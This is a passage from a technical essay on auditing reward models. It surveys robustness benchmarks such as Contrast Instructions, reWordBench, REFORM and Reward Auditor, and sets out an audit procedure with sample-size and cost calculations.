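Suppose the rule fits in 90% of pairs and, as in the earlier example, the responses differ as intended in 56% of those. Suppose also that the responses are otherwise about equally good in 80% of the pairs that meet both conditions. By the product rule, the argument for the label then works in only $0.9 \times 0.56 \times 0.8 \approx 40\%$ of pairs. Some of the other labels may still be right by luck, for example because the poem with commas is also the duller one.

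A perfect verifier raises the 56% to 100% and the product to 72%, but leaves the other two factors unchanged.

Models may also be too quick to accept that a relation applies. GPT-5.2 accepted almost 99% of SANE's relations at this stage, whereas the human reviewers of IF-RewardBench removed 28.8% of its dominance pairs. The texts and questions differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a good reason to have people check a sample.

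### Changing the instruction

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023; a different group from RMBoost's) tested whether reward models detect small but important differences between instructions. Their benchmark, Contrast Instructions, contains pairs such as a question about the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the same question about additive ones.

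They built it from four datasets of human-ranked responses, covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases. They used a text model to score how similar the instructions were, and kept pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.9 out of 1. The lower limit keeps the instructions similar, and the upper limit is meant to exclude pairs with the same meaning.

Each test item has two instructions, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the response humans prefer for each, $y_1$ and $y_2$. *Response consistency* is how often $r(x_1,y_1) > r(x_1,y_2)$, and *instruction consistency* is how often $r(x_1,y_1) > r(x_2,y_1)$. The reward models were built on LLaMA-7B, which is very weak by today's standards.

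| | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Ordinary preference pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% | 75.6% |
| Further trained on contrasting pairs | 64.2% | 62.9% | 76.6% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% | – |

The standard reward model was right on about three quarters of ordinary pairs but barely better than chance at matching responses to similar instructions. Its scores probably depended mostly on the general features of good answers, and less on whether a response answered the question.

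A reward model's instruction consistency is harder to interpret, because ordinary training allows each instruction's scores to shift. A fairer test would use IOPO's sum, in which these shifts cancel out.

The second row of the table shows the circularity problem. Training on pairs in the benchmark's format raised the two consistency scores by 11 and 14 points but raised accuracy on ordinary pairs by only one point. Shen and colleagues themselves call the consistency gains unfair. Nobody could tell from these figures alone whether the reward model had become more useful or just better at the test.

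They therefore used both reward models to train policies on questions from the website Stack Exchange, and had people rate the policies' answers to 500 new questions. The more consistent reward model raised the usefulness rating from 50.9% to 57.8%, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. The training did help, though the one-point gain on ordinary pairs would not have suggested it.

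The human figures come from three of the researchers, who voted on 100 items. They disagreed with the benchmark on almost a fifth of the items, perhaps because some responses suit both instructions. For example, a cat poem without commas is a good response to both "a cat poem" and "a cat poem with no commas". Similarity scores can't rule out this kind of overlap.

### Changing the wording

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changes the wording of RewardBench's pairs in 28 ways while keeping the meaning. Some changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks around each text. Others imitate everyday noise, such as typos and paraphrases. Still others target one subject, such as programming, where one change adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Crome mostly beat RRM on this benchmark.

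The test compared rankings rather than scores because a change can make a text slightly worse without altering its meaning. Adding ten quotation marks makes a response uglier, so a lower score may be reasonable, but if both responses have them, the better one should still rank higher.

When Wu and colleagues changed the test pairs, all ten reward models lost accuracy, and some fell below chance on certain changes. In the original mathematics pairs, every correct solution gave its answer in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one gave it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. A new test made in the same way as the original pairs would have had the same difference in format, so it would not have revealed that the model relied on it.

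They also trained a reward model to give similar scores to a response and its paraphrase. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after the changes.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase-trained, original | Paraphrase-trained, altered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
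| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The paraphrase training reduced every drop in accuracy, including for changes very different from paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original pairs and, for safety, on the altered pairs too. When Wu and colleagues used each reward model to select or train on responses, a judge model preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained one in up to 59% of comparisons. They checked the paraphrases only on a small scale, so some may have changed the meaning.

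A change can preserve a response's meaning and still break a hard constraint. A paraphrase of a comma-free poem can easily contain a comma, and the ten quotation marks violate "no quotation marks". A tester therefore has to run the verifier again after each change. Similarly, a reward model trained to give every paraphrase the same score may learn to ignore commas, so developers should use only paraphrases that satisfy the same constraints as the original.

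### Letting the reward model lead the search

These tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses the reward model to search for its own failures. Its method, REFORM, looks for clearly good responses that the reward model scores low and clearly bad responses that it scores high.

To find a good response with a low score, the method starts with a policy trained to write good responses. At each step, the policy proposes its five most likely next tokens. The reward model scores the text so far with each token added, and the method favours the token with the lowest score while trying to keep the text fluent. To find a bad response with a high score, the method uses a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours the highest-scoring token.

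Pathmanathan and Huang applied this to 5% of the training pairs in two datasets about helpful and harmless answers. They added the failures to the data with corrected labels and trained a new reward model. On average, it handled padding, repetition and misspellings better, but capitalised words slightly worse. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, which is about three and nine fewer correct pairs out of 512.

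The weak point is deciding whether a response is clearly good, which Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked by rating how harmful it was. In one example, someone asks what to put in a friend's shampoo bottle as a prank. The reward model gave 3.2 to a suggestion of glitter or confetti, 0.7 to one of cat litter and crushed vitamins, and −3.6 to a garbled refusal. The paper counts the refusal's low score as a failure because the refusal is harmless, but many people would also score it low.

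Constraints make blind spots easier to find because a program can check whether a response meets them. A developer could search for comma-free poems with low scores and have a program confirm that they have no commas. The program can't tell whether the poems are any good, so people would still have to read them.

REFORM finds failures but doesn't explain them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests explanations and tests them by changing the responses. It identified six likely biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. A developer could use such a list to decide what to vary in an audit.

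### An audit step by step

An audit of a reward model trained on implied labels could combine these tests with human choices:

1. **Group the pairs by relation and constraint type.** For instance, one group might contain pairs in which the stricter instruction adds a length limit, and another might contain disjoint instructions about style. A good average can hide a bad group. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations, which focus on a reward model's weaknesses, predict the trained policy's performance better than averages do.
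2. **Vary one unlabelled quality at a time.** Take two copies of a comma-free text about goldfish and put a false claim in one. Both still satisfy the constraint, so the implied labels don't rank them, but the accurate copy should score higher. Repeat this with tone, length and other qualities that the training pairs kept constant or confounded with compliance.
3. **Include ties and incomparable pairs.** If two poems satisfy the same constraints and people like them equally, the reward model shouldn't systematically favour the longer one. For incomparable pairs, only people can supply the right order.
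4. **Collect human choices where compliance and quality pull apart**, as with a stilted comma-free poem and a lovely one with a comma. If possible, ask the people who wrote the instructions. Record which response they prefer and, separately, which one they think follows the instruction better. Add a random sample of ordinary pairs from each group, because hand-picked conflicts don't show how common conflicts are.
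5. **Compare the error rates by group**, and use the human choices to separate labels the reward model failed to learn from labels that were wrong.

Suppose people reverse the implied label in 20 of 200 random pairs from one group, or 10%. The 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{200}} \approx 0.042,$$

or 4 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 6% and 14%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs.

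Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring the reversal rate of one. If one group of 200 pairs has 10% reversals and another has 15%, the 5-point difference has a margin of error of 6.5 points, so it could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size, a developer needs about 680 pairs per group.

Careless annotators can make the labels look worse than they are. Suppose the true reversal rate is 10%, and each annotator mistakenly picks the response they like less 10% of the time. The measured rate is then $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$. If we take the majority vote of three annotators who make their mistakes independently, the measured rate falls to about 12%.

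For the single changes in step 2, a developer can compare the same pair before and after the change, which removes much of the random variation between pairs. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this for ten kinds of change, using the Bradley–Terry probability of the better response. It reports a problem only if the average drop in that probability is unlikely to be due to chance and is large compared with how much the drops vary. If the probability falls by 0.03 on average and the drops have a standard deviation of 0.15, the effect size is $0.03/0.15 = 0.2$. With 200 pairs, the test statistic is $0.2 \times \sqrt{200} \approx 2.8$, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the developer still has to decide whether such a small drop matters.

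Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If 20 independent groups are tested at the usual 5% threshold and none has a real problem, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Zang and colleagues use a statistical correction that limits the share of false alarms among the reported problems.

An audit with 12 groups of 200 pairs and three annotators per pair needs 7,200 judgements. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per judgement, the audit would cost at least $7,200, far less than even a small contract with a data vendor.

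Good results on a fixed set of responses don't guarantee a good policy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that correcting a bias in a reward model can help one policy and harm another even when all benchmark scores are identical, because the effect also depends on the starting policy. A developer should repeat the audit on responses the policy generates during training. They also need new pairs after each correction, because a reward model trained on the old pairs may have learned only to judge those pairs correctly.
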